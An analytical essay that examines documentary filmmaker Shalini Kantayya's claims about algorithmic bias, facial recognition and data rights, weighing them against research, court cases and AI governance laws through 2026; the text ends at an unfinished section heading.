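# Shalini Kantayya's public views on AI accountability and technology governance

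## Who is Shalini Kantayya, and what does she say is wrong with algorithmic decisions?

Shalini Kantayya is an American documentary filmmaker and activist. Her film *Coded Bias* (2020) is about algorithmic bias, in which software that makes or shapes decisions produces systematically worse errors or outcomes for one group of people than for another. Before that, she made *A Drop of Life*, which grew out of a true story about a prepaid card system on a village water pump in India, and *Catching the Sun*, her first feature documentary, which is about small-scale solar power and what it could do for working people. In 2020 she told the writer Reena Shah that all of her work has to do with how "disruptive technologies impact equality". After *Coded Bias* she made *TikTok, Boom.* (2022), about the video app and the software that picks what its users see.

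Kantayya came to the subject as an outsider, by her own account. On *Beyond Bias in AI with Shalini Kantayya*, a spring 2021 episode of the podcast Pondering AI, she said that when she began the film three years earlier she "did not know what an algorithm even was", and that her ideas about AI came from Steven Spielberg and Stanley Kubrick. Then she read *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's book on harmful scoring systems, and saw a TED talk by Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. In WIRED's *This Film Examines the Biases in the Code That Runs Our Lives*, she recalled dreading parties for two years because somebody might ask what she was working on. In *HotDocs Interview* (Mjølkeråen, 2020), she called herself a "barstool scientist". Most of her factual claims come from other people's research, so it is worth checking how accurately she reports it.

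### The film and the research behind it

*Coded Bias* opens with Buolamwini trying to build an art project on face-tracking software, which does not detect her face until she puts on a white mask. Kantayya then shows London police stopping a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform after a false match, and Brooklyn tenants fighting facial recognition in their building. She also includes a young woman in China who approves of social credit scoring and a Houston teacher, Daniel Santos, whom a scoring system rated ineffective. Buolamwini's 2019 testimony to Congress gave Kantayya an ending, and she said in Filmmaker Magazine's *Male Science Fiction Movies are About Men Having a Romance* that she did not have a documentary until then. The film premiered at Sundance in January 2020. PBS's *Coded Bias* (2021) dates the television premiere to March 22, 2021, and Netflix began streaming the film two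 weeks later.

The research at the center of the film is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labeled each face by skin type and gender, and ran the set through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender. The products misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst one misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. These products did face analysis, which guesses traits. Facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity, is a different task, but Kantayya tends to speak of the two as one.

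The main evidence on facial recognition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests vendors' algorithms. In 2019 its researchers reported that many algorithms confused two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others, though the gaps were much smaller in some of the most accurate algorithms. Overall accuracy has improved a lot since *Gender Shades*, but at least some products still produce unequal false matches. In December 2025 Britain's Home Office published tests of an algorithm that police used to search their national database. At looser settings, it wrongly returned Black and Asian people far more often than white people. The size of the gap depends on the product and on the threshold its operator chooses, so neither the 2018 *Gender Shades* figures nor a vendor's best score describes the whole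 field.

### Where she has said it

Nearly everything Kantayya has said in public about AI dates from the two years after the film's premiere. She spoke to Mjølkeråen in June 2020 and answered questions in Stanford HAI's *Coded Bias* (2020) that September, before a panel there. The WIRED and Filmmaker Magazine interviews followed around the November release. Northwestern Engineering's *Humans Have the Power to Decode Bias in AI* covers her talk of February 23, 2021. Several interviews came with the Netflix release in April 2021: Independent Lens' *“Coded Bias” Explores Blurring of Real and Imagined Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a conversation with Luke Parker in *I Have Never Seen Power Like This Before*, and the Your Undivided Attention podcast episode *Spotlight — Coded Bias*.

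Few sources record Kantayya's views after 2022. Principia's 2025 speaker listing, *Shalini Kantayya*, advertises a talk on bias, data privacy and civil rights but doesn't quote her. The film is still touring, mostly with Buolamwini. Design Matters interviewed her during a five-year anniversary world tour, and the Institute for Ethics in AI (2026) recorded her in Nairobi. No statement by Kantayya from 2023 to 2026 on generative AI or catastrophic risk has come to light, so her views on both are unknown.

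### Three complaints in one sentence

Kantayya makes three complaints about algorithmic systems in her interviews: they are biased or inaccurate, nobody independent tested them before use, and no elected official agreed to their use. She usually raises more than one at once. In a single sentence to Shah, she said that facial recognition was already in wide and largely secret use, that no elected official had approved it, and that it had serious racial and gender biases. Each complaint needs different evidence, and fixing one problem can leave the others unsolved.

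The complaint about bias is the easiest to check and the most likely to become outdated, because engineers can improve a product. At Stanford she pressed the complaint about testing, saying that people trust systems nobody has "properly vetted for accuracy", for bias or for unintended harm, although these systems already help decide who gets a job or health care and how long a prison sentence lasts. She therefore supports an FDA for algorithms, a public agency that would check them before wide use. Her claim about vetting goes a little too far for facial recognition, since NIST had tested vendors' algorithms for years before the film. But vendors chose whether to take part, and no federal law required police to buy only software that had passed.

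Kantayya also asks who gets to decide how these systems are used, a question that hardly depends on their accuracy. When the host of Pondering AI asked whether some uses would need more scrutiny even if the systems worked perfectly, she answered "Absolutely" and went on to ask who decides when anyone uses facial recognition at all. She also asked Parker whether a person on probation would still go to a protest knowing that police could scan every face there. With error-free software, police would learn exactly who came, and the protester would lose any chance of going unnoticed through a misidentification. Progress since 2018 therefore weakens her complaint about bias but, if anything, strengthens this one.

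She has not worked out who should decide instead. She told Mjølkeråen that it should not be people with an economic interest in the technology, and in several interviews she asks for oversight by elected officials. Elected officials can approve bad systems too, as happened in Houston.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Her favorite example is a résumé-sorting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. As she tells it, Amazon wanted to make hiring fairer and used records of whom it had hired, promoted and kept, but the tool discriminated against anyone it could identify as a woman. Jeffrey Dastin broke the story for Reuters in 2018 in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, and his sources support the core of her account. Engineers trained the models on ten years of résumés submitted to the company, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés that included the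 word "women's", as in a women's chess club, and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges.

The rest of her account follows Dastin's report less closely. Dastin described an effort to automate the search for talent and did not mention fairness as the goal. Northwestern Engineering's summary of her talk describes the project the same way. According to that summary, Kantayya said the model effectively erased women from the hiring pool. Nothing in Dastin's report supports that claim. Dastin wrote that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Nobody has identified a woman who lost a job because of it. Kantayya tends to leave out the part of the story that best supports her case. Amazon's engineers edited the models to ignore the offending terms but could not be sure the models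 would not pick up other signs of gender, and the company disbanded the team.

She also told Filmmaker Magazine that the Apple Card, on which the wife of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak got worse terms than he did, was a case of a computer picking up historical inequality. But New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women.

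### Arrest data and crime data

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. Kantayya objects to it with a joke about living near Wall Street. She told Parker that "we don't have crime data. We have arrest data." If police make more arrests in neighborhoods they already watch closely, software trained on arrests will send them back, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the forecast.

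Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this loop in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran a published version of the PredPol algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime and compared its forecasts with survey-based estimates of drug use. Estimated use was roughly equal across racial groups, but the algorithm would have directed police toward Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

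Taken literally, though, her line is wrong. American police also record crimes that victims report, and a federal survey of households covers unreported crimes. PredPol's makers said they used crime reports and excluded arrests. Burglary victims usually call the police, so burglary records partly reflect actual burglary, but drug sales have no victim to call, so those records mostly show where officers looked. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (P. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler, 2018) reports a field trial comparing days when Los Angeles patrols followed an algorithm with days when they followed human analysts. The trial found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests, which suggests that the human alternative was no better. However, Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol, and the trial doesn't show whether patrols under either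 method were fair.

### What the court decided about Daniel Santos

Kantayya's account of Santos needs the most correction. On Pondering AI, she said that an algorithm wrongly rated him a bad teacher and that he was denied due process. She added that the court "overturned it" and said that anyone firing him had to tell him why. When WIRED's interviewer described him as "fired", she answered "Right."

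The Houston school district rated teachers with a value-added model, which estimates how much a teacher adds to students' test scores. The software company SAS compared the average growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A ratio under −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands. From 2012 to 2014, student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

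The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017). The district asked the judge, Stephen Smith, to rule for it on every claim without a trial. In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), he rejected the claims that the scores had no rational link to good teaching, that the system was unconstitutionally vague, and that it denied teachers equal protection. He let only the procedural due process claim go forward. SAS kept its formulas secret, the district did not audit the scores, and the teachers' own expert could not reproduce them even with far more access than a teacher had. Teachers therefore had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation", Smith wrote. The teachers sought an injunction against future use of the scores, and Smith did not reinstate anyone.

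The case then settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers announced in *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district had agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and not to use value-added scores to terminate a teacher for as long as that teacher could not independently test or challenge the score. The union described Santos as an award-winning sixth-grade teacher at Navarro Middle School whom the method had rated ineffective. Neither the union's announcement nor the court's opinion mentions a dismissal in his case.

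Kantayya has the principle nearly right, since Smith applied a rule that entitles a public school teacher to reasons detailed enough to expose a mistake. But the case supports her complaint about testing far better than her complaint about accuracy. One of the teachers' experts agreed under questioning that good evidence linked the scores to a teacher's effect on test results, and Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The case also raises a problem for anyone who thinks elected approval is the cure, because Houston's elected school board had endorsed the policy. Test results still count in Houston, where student outcomes make up 35 of the 100 points in teacher ratings for 2025–2026 (Houston ISD, 2025).

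### Can a machine only repeat the past?

More generally, Kantayya said on Pondering AI that machines, unlike humans, cannot create a different future, because algorithms can only be trained on past data and the past is full of inequality. She described this to Mjølkeråen as "algorithmic determinism".

Her claim is false of machines in general. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Her claim is closer to the truth for decisions about people. Employers can't simulate how a rejected applicant would have done, so designers rely on records instead. But people still choose how to use those records, including which outcome the system predicts, which facts it may use, and how high a score a person needs.

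Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed how much that choice matters in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to include health as well as cost, the gap shrank by 84 percent, and the new version still learned from records of the same unequal care.

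Kantayya uses science fiction to present her argument, and it does not always help. She told Independent Lens that people too often treat AI as something from a distant future, and that she wanted to show what it was already doing. Yet the film's AI narrator borrows from HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its early lines are transcripts from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and sexist messages within 16 hours of its release on Twitter. She told Mjølkeråen she wanted viewers to ask whether they would let "that same technology" decide who gets health care or how long someone spends in prison. But Tay, which picked up abuse from strangers online, was a different technology from Houston's system, which compared test scores.

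She also doubts that a system without ethics, empathy or compassion is truly intelligent. The Institute for Gender and the Economy framed its summary of one of her talks around this question. Her doubt is about what "intelligent" should mean, which is separate from how well a system does its job, such as ranking job applicants.

The best reply to her pessimism comes from the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the health care study, in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). Years earlier, he and Marianne Bertrand had sent employers thousands of invented résumés and found that applicants with white-sounding names got more callbacks. That took months and gave them no way to change the minds of the people doing the hiring. In the health care study, researchers could examine the algorithm's scores directly, find the cause of the bias and test a repair. Human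 judgment also has critics in Houston. After Texas took over the school district in 2023, a teacher and union vice president named Daniel Santos, probably the same man, told Houston Public Media that administrators' spot observations of classrooms were "inconsistent" and "worthless".

Kantayya could accept most of this and still ask who gets to do the measuring. Obermeyer and colleagues had patients' records as well as their scores. Houston's teachers had neither the formula nor the data behind their colleagues' scores, and the district had told them that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everybody. She could add that a biased manager affects only the applicants he or she reviews, while a vendor can sell the same faulty model to hundreds of employers. The advantage Mullainathan describes exists only where someone outside the company can inspect the system and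 someone has the power to order a repair. Her demand for independent testing is therefore a better argument than her claim that machines are stuck in the past.

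## What laws does she want, and does the comparison with food and drug safety hold?

Independent testing of algorithms would need a law behind it, and Kantayya has asked for several laws. When Stanford HAI asked her in September 2020 how to correct the imbalance of power between technology companies and the people their algorithms affect, she answered, "Laws." Elsewhere in the interview she named hiring, health care, prison sentences and housing as areas that algorithms already affect. In April 2021, TNW's *Coded Bias director Shalini Kantayya* (2021) reported her demands for a pause on facial recognition, a US data law resembling the European Union's GDPR, and an FDA for algorithms. The same month, she told Parker there were "big holes" to close in Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

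She has said little about how the agency would work. Her most specific description is in BU Spark!'s *Coded Bias Film Reveals the Faults in Our Technology*, an account of a Boston University screening where she asked for some way of vetting products before they spread and of "proving that they'll do no harm before they're commercially available".

### Where the idea comes from

Kantayya credits the FDA idea to Cathy O'Neil, who proposes it in *Coded Bias*. O'Neil had expressed hope that a government agency would one day audit algorithms in an earlier interview about her book, with John Light for Bill Moyers's website. The fullest early version of the idea is *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) by Andrew Tutt, a lawyer who wanted Congress to bar the sale of certain algorithms until an agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use. He built on Ryan Calo's 2014 proposal for a federal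 robotics commission and a 2013 article by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl that proposed an FDA for financial products.

Tutt worried mostly about software that could kill people, in cars, operating rooms and power grids, and suggested sorting algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain. A program that follows fixed instructions would be a "white box" and could escape federal scrutiny. That scheme would fit Kantayya's cases poorly, because Houston's teacher scores came from a fixed calculation and would probably have counted as a white box even though the formula was secret. To help people like Daniel Santos, an agency would have to sort systems by what is at stake for the person.

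### Drugs, food and cars

Kantayya told Stanford HAI, "Having an FDA doesn't mean I don't like food," and has used versions of the line since. On Pondering AI, she also compared AI to cars before seat belt laws and to medicines sold without usage labels. These comparisons involve quite different kinds of regulation.

Before selling a drug, a company must run controlled trials and persuade the FDA that the drug is safe and works for a stated use. Tutt recounts that Congress first required review before sale in 1938, a year after a Tennessee company sold an untested medicine containing diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. More than a hundred people died, most of them children. Under similar rules for hiring algorithms, a vendor might test its tool on applicants for warehouse jobs, and the agency would approve it only for those jobs. An employer who then used it to choose nurses would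 be using it off-label. Doctors may legally prescribe drugs off-label, but Tutt would let the agency punish off-label use of an algorithm.

Most food doesn't go through a process like this. The FDA reviews some additives, but otherwise it mainly sets standards, inspects plants and oversees recalls. Kantayya's favorite line therefore relies on food regulation, which mostly lacks the approval step she wants.

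Cars are regulated more like food than like drugs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes standards, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the agency can order a recall if a defect turns up. Tutt cites reports from 2016 that the agency might ask Congress for power to approve technology before it reached the road, which would have been a first. If hiring tools were regulated the way cars are, an agency would publish the tests they must pass, vendors would certify their own products, and investigators would follow up complaints.

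Recalls are harder to copy. A vendor can patch its software quickly, but the applicants it already wrongly rejected have moved on, and many never knew that software was involved. A useful recall would make employers find those people and reconsider them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone part of the way by making companies delete algorithms they built with improperly obtained data. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, and her coauthors called this remedy promising in *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021).

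Labels are the lightest option. A hiring tool's label would state which jobs and applicants the vendor had tested it on, how often each group passed, and the tool's known failures. But the employer would be the one reading the label, even though the applicant bears the harm when the tool fails. Tutt cites Posner and Weyl's warning that disclosure is a "notoriously weak" form of regulation.

None of these would deal with all three of Kantayya's complaints. Testing can find bias and inaccuracy, but even a well-tested tool will get some individuals wrong, and a teacher with a wrong score needs an explanation and a way to appeal. Testing also can't resolve her complaint that no elected official agreed to these systems. To decide whether its police should scan faces at all, a city needs a council vote.

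### What would count as fair?

An agency can't approve a hiring tool as unbiased until somebody has defined bias. As an invented example, suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women, and 100 of the men and 60 of the women could do the job well. The tool passes 60 of the men and 36 of the women.

| Standard | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who pass | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | Ratio of 0.6 |
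| Share of capable applicants who pass | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | Equal |
| Share of those passed who are capable | 50 of 60 (83%) | 30 of 36 (83%) | Equal |

US employment guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Tutt borrowed the same threshold as a possible standard for job-screening software. The tool fails that standard, although it treats men and women alike by the other two. To reach 0.8 without passing more people overall, the vendor would have to move at least seven passes from men to women. Whether that would be a correction or a quota depends partly on the evidence that more of the men were capable. If that evidence comes from supervisors' ratings, the supervisors may have been biased too.

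The four-fifths rule can also mislead when groups are very small or very large. If 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women pass, the ratio is 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold, but one more woman passing would erase the gap. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.82, which meets the threshold even though 900 fewer women passed. A tool that passed people at random would score close to 1 but be useless to the employer. An agency would therefore also need evidence that the tool picks good workers, just as the FDA requires evidence that a drug is effective as well as safe.

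American courts have avoided choosing a single number. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, people can challenge a neutral-looking rule that harms one protected group more than others. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026), the doctrine began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. In an employment case, a ratio of 0.6 would be only the starting point. The employer could still win by showing that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, unless the applicant could point to a less harmful alternative that the employer had refused to adopt. A judge can work through those questions case by case, but an agency approving hundreds of products would need something closer to a fixed passing score.

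O'Neil has been clearer about this than Kantayya. In AlgorithmWatch's *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions* (2020), she wanted legislators to describe, for each law, what a compliant algorithm would look like, and companies to use only algorithms that had passed an audit. She had told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that a data scientist could carry out such a moral choice but should not make it. Her position suggests that, on Kantayya's question of who decides, elected lawmakers would choose the standard and the agency would apply it.

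### Is the United States a "wild, wild West"?

On Pondering AI, Kantayya called AI "an unregulated sector of society unlike any other". For many of the decisions she cares about, that was wrong when she said it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hiring whether a manager or a program screens applicants, and other federal laws cover housing, credit and background reports. In August 2021 Slaughter and colleagues argued that the FTC could already use several of these laws against harmful algorithms, though they also described limits to its powers. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, made a similar case about hiring in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). In her view, the old question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires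 still applies to AI.

Federal law had no general requirement to test a hiring tool before using it. Discrimination law mostly applies after the harm has occurred, when somebody complains, and a rejected applicant rarely has the pass rates needed to do so. The EEOC could not simply have created a testing requirement itself. The agency says its power to issue binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

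Kantayya, an independent filmmaker herself, also told Stanford HAI that there are "arguably" more laws governing an independent filmmaker trying to get on PBS than governing Facebook. She made the same claim to Parker without the "arguably". As a count of laws, this is almost certainly false. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and put it under a 20-year privacy order, and the federal housing department charged it with discrimination in housing ads. Many of the rules a PBS filmmaker has to follow are the broadcaster's own editorial and funding standards, not laws.

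She has a better point about responsibility for content. A filmmaker who defames somebody can be sued, and so can the broadcaster, while Section 230 protects Facebook when a user posts the same thing. But she also complained that Facebook refused to impose truth standards on political speech. The First Amendment would probably stop Congress from requiring such standards.

### Could an agency do the job?

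Unlike a pill, software changes after approval, often weekly. The FDA has faced this problem with medical software. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017) proposed that developers disclose the information underlying their algorithms, so that hospitals and insurers could keep evaluating the algorithms after the FDA's review. Congress has since let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device, so that the maker doesn't need new approval for every planned update. An agency regulating hiring software could do the same, provided employers kept reporting results.

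General-purpose AI is harder to regulate this way because an employer can paste résumés into a chatbot and ask for the best ten without anyone having sold it a hiring product. Tutt proposed approving an algorithm for particular uses, as an agency might approve a self-driving system only for highways. That works if somebody is responsible for the use, so the employer would have to bear at least part of the duty to test.

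Another worry is that an agency would be slow or captured by the industry it regulates. Delay does harm when it leaves decisions to a biased manager, though it can also save people. According to Tutt, the FDA held up thalidomide for a year because it doubted the maker's claims, and during that year doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Tutt also argued that state legislatures are just as vulnerable to capture, and recommended a politically insulated agency modeled on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

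Later events have weakened that advice. The Trump administration told the bureau to stop most of its work in February 2025. Trump also removed two EEOC commissioners, including Burrows, which left the commission without enough members to act until October. The Supreme Court later ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may remove many appointed officials without cause, according to *The Big Ten*, an account of the commission by the law firm Constangy. Slaughter is the former FTC commissioner who had wanted stronger action on algorithms.

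This is awkward for both Kantayya and Tutt. She wants experts free of economic interests, and she wants elected officials in charge, but voters elected the president who reversed these agencies' priorities. A statute that set the standard and let injured people sue would be harder to undo than a sympathetic agency's priorities.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law of the kind she asked for. It lists hiring, education, credit and policing among its high-risk uses, and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for them. But the vendor of a hiring tool normally certifies its own compliance, which makes the law closer to car safety regulation than to drug approval. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses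 such as hiring.

Colorado's 2024 law, as first enacted, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Rejected applicants would have had the right to learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Houston's teachers had lacked similar rights. Legislators then postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Dates have also shifted in Europe, so the original texts show what lawmakers wanted more reliably than what employers must do today.

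New York City requires something like a label. Since July 2023, employers there that use automated hiring tools have had to get a yearly independent audit and publish the ratios between groups' pass rates. An employer using the invented tool would have to post the 0.6 ratio on its website but could keep using the tool, because the city set no minimum. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found audit reports from 18. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because it leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether their software is covered.

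Federal policy has moved away from what Kantayya wants. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact liability from its rules for recipients of federal funds, according to National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on testing selection methods were unlawful. Tutt was working in that office when he proposed borrowing the guidelines' 80 percent rule. In July the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting figures on the race and sex of companies' workers, Greene reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact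 For Discrimination Cases* (2026) reported that the FTC gave up such cases in August. By October the EEOC had sent the White House its plan to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (2026).

The statute has not changed. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the June opinion binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain available. An applicant can still sue over the hypothetical tool but is less likely to get federal help. "Wild West" therefore describes federal enforcement more fairly now than it did in 2021.

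State laws are under pressure too. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and singled out Colorado's for criticism. A bipartisan House draft that Roll Call (2026) described in June would block state laws on AI development for three years. It's not obvious that a rule about how employers use a hiring tool would count as a law on AI development.

The AI Civil Rights Act is probably the bill that best matches Kantayya's demand for civil rights protection. It would prohibit discriminatory algorithms in major decisions and require independent evaluation before and after use, but Congress has not passed it. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Center for Civil Rights and Technology discussed her group's work on the bill in *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2026).

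Representative Sara Jacobs of California would rely on existing agencies instead of creating a new one. Under her bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026* (2026), any agency that enforces a federal law could write rules for algorithmic systems if it found that their use was likely to contribute materially to violations of that law. In her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bill to Hold AI Accountable* (2026), Jacobs gives the example of the housing department requiring landlords' screening tools to undergo bias tests before use. This would provide the vetting Kantayya asked for without an agency like the FDA. The bill would also give the EEOC the rulemaking power it now lacks.

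But agencies would not have to use the power. An agency that identified a problem but wrote no rule would only have to explain why in a report to Congress and the public. The bill also uses existing law to define harm, so an agency that no longer treats unequal results as a violation would have little reason to require tests for them.

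## Why does she call data rights civil rights?

Jacobs's bill deals with software that makes decisions about people. Kantayya also wants limits on what companies and police can learn about people. "Data rights are the unfinished business of the civil rights movement," she told TNW. By data rights she means people's legal claims over information about themselves, such as consent, access, correction and deletion.

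Others linked data rights to civil rights before Kantayya. Moy (2026) describes an American media justice movement of the 1950s to 1980s that treated information policy as a civil rights matter. Advocates then turned to individual freedom as the commercial internet grew, and since 2013 many have tried to combine the two traditions. The best precedent for Kantayya's slogan is probably the Supreme Court's 1958 ruling that Alabama could not make the NAACP hand over its membership lists, because members identified in the past had lost jobs and faced threats.

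She doesn't much like the word "privacy" and told Parker that "invasive surveillance" is more accurate. The change helps her argument because "privacy" can sound like a personal taste that some people have outgrown. In Monsters & Critics' *Shalini Kantayya on her 2022 Sundance documentary TikTok Boom*, she recalled a young influencer, Deja Foxx, telling her that privacy was a thing of the past. But "surveillance" fits some of her cases badly, since Houston's school district, for instance, wasn't spying on Daniel Santos.

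### From profiles to lost freedoms

Kantayya's argument, pieced together from her interviews, is that free speech, assembly and equal treatment depend on control over data. On this view, companies and police can build detailed profiles of people and use the profiles to influence or punish them. People then speak and gather less freely, and some are treated worse than others.

The evidence for detailed profiles is good, but it has limits. In a 2013 study of 58,000 Facebook volunteers, Michal Kosinski and colleagues found that a model using only their "likes" could distinguish Black from white users 95 percent of the time and Democrats from Republicans 85 percent of the time. It predicted personality much less accurately, so Kantayya's phrase "a complete psychological profile" is an exaggeration.

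Her evidence on influence is weaker. She told Stanford HAI that a Facebook voting experiment was troubling because it "disrupts our notion of free will". In 2010 the company showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already done so. Researchers estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes, mostly through friends of the people who saw it. But the direct effect was less than half a percentage point, and the message didn't favor a candidate. Even if free will isn't at stake, it is worrying that a platform might swing a very close election by reminding only one side's voters.

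Companies have also used data against critics. Barrett (2026) recounts in *Information Looking for People* how ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, used the journalist Emily Baker-White's TikTok account to track her movements after she reported on the company.

Kantayya's example for freedom of assembly is the protester on probation who fears a face scan. In a similar British case, Ed Bridges said that South Wales Police had scanned his face at a 2018 protest against an arms fair. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of facial recognition unlawful. It found that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or gender bias. The case doesn't show that scanning keeps people away from protests. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell after Edward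 Snowden revealed mass surveillance, but reading an article is different from marching. Kantayya's example is plausible because a judge could send the protester back to jail, which gives them more reason than most to stay away, but it is less informative about protesters in general.

Her example about speech needs correcting. She told Parker that Facebook's algorithm hid a post at the bottom of the feed when Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to regulate the company. In fact, Facebook took down several of Warren's ads in March 2019, citing a rule against using its logo, and restored them after Politico reported the removal. Ranking is the harder problem because users usually can't tell when their posts have been moved down the feed, whereas Warren's campaign could see that its ads were gone.

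American law may not be able to do much about it. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment generally protects a platform's choices about which posts to show. The justices left open whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

Just Security's *Digital Privacy Legislation is Civil Rights Legislation* argues that privacy is a matter of equal treatment, because people lose jobs and credit over the inferences companies draw from their data. In 2016 ProPublica bought a housing ad on Facebook that excluded users whom Facebook had sorted into Black, Hispanic and Asian American "affinity" groups. After civil rights groups sued under existing discrimination law, Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting people by age, gender or ZIP code. So equal treatment doesn't always require control over data, since banning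 the harmful use can also work. The protester depends more on that control, because discrimination law doesn't help someone whom the police have correctly identified.

### China, Europe and the "lawless" United States

Kantayya usually explains data law by comparing China, Europe and the United States. She says China's government has unfettered access to data, Europe treats data rights as human rights, and the United States has almost no rules. She told Martin (2020), in *Shalini Kantayya shows how sci-fi is becoming reality in her AI doc*, that China shows "where we could be in five minutes with no laws".

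Her account of China is the least accurate of the three. She told Stanford HAI that the government gives people a social credit score, which their friends' scores can affect. China has no single national score for every citizen. Courts keep a blacklist of people who ignore judgments, such as orders to repay a debt, and bar them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Some cities have tried points schemes, often with little effect on daily life. The detail about friends resembles the way Sesame Credit, a voluntary commercial score from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, took users' social connections into account. The young woman in *Coded Bias* who says that her face "represents the state of your credit" also confuses face payment with credit scoring.

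But her approval is common. In a 2019 study by Genia Kostka, about 80 percent of 2,209 Chinese internet users approved of social credit systems, although some may have been reluctant to criticize the government. Officials wrote rules for the blacklists, so a shortage of law did not produce them. Chinese citizens instead lack a reliable way to challenge the state.

Kantayya herself noted that Europe's GDPR "needs enforcement", and she was right. Ireland's regulator oversees many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. It did not fine any of them until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. It later fined Meta €1.2 billion and TikTok €530 million. In 2022, French, Italian and Greek regulators each fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects images of faces from the internet, €20 million, but they have had trouble making it pay.

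The GDPR also had less to do with her London scenes than she implies. She told TNW that she could not have filmed a police trial of facial recognition in the United States, where no law would have made it transparent to her. But the GDPR doesn't cover police work, which has separate data rules. British police did let observers watch, but that did not prevent the false match in her film.

Kantayya called the United States "essentially a lawless country when it comes to data protection". The country does have such laws, but protection depends heavily on where people live and what kind of data is involved, which is a real problem. It has no general federal privacy law, but it has had rules for credit reports since 1970 and for medical records since the 1990s. Californians added a right to privacy to their constitution in 1972, and it applies to businesses as well as government (Ozer, 2025).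 Kantayya also said that Americans have "no rights" to biometric data such as their faces, but an Illinois law has given residents such rights since 2008. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used that law to sue Clearview, which agreed in 2022 to stop selling its face database to most private companies nationwide.

### The Universal Declaration

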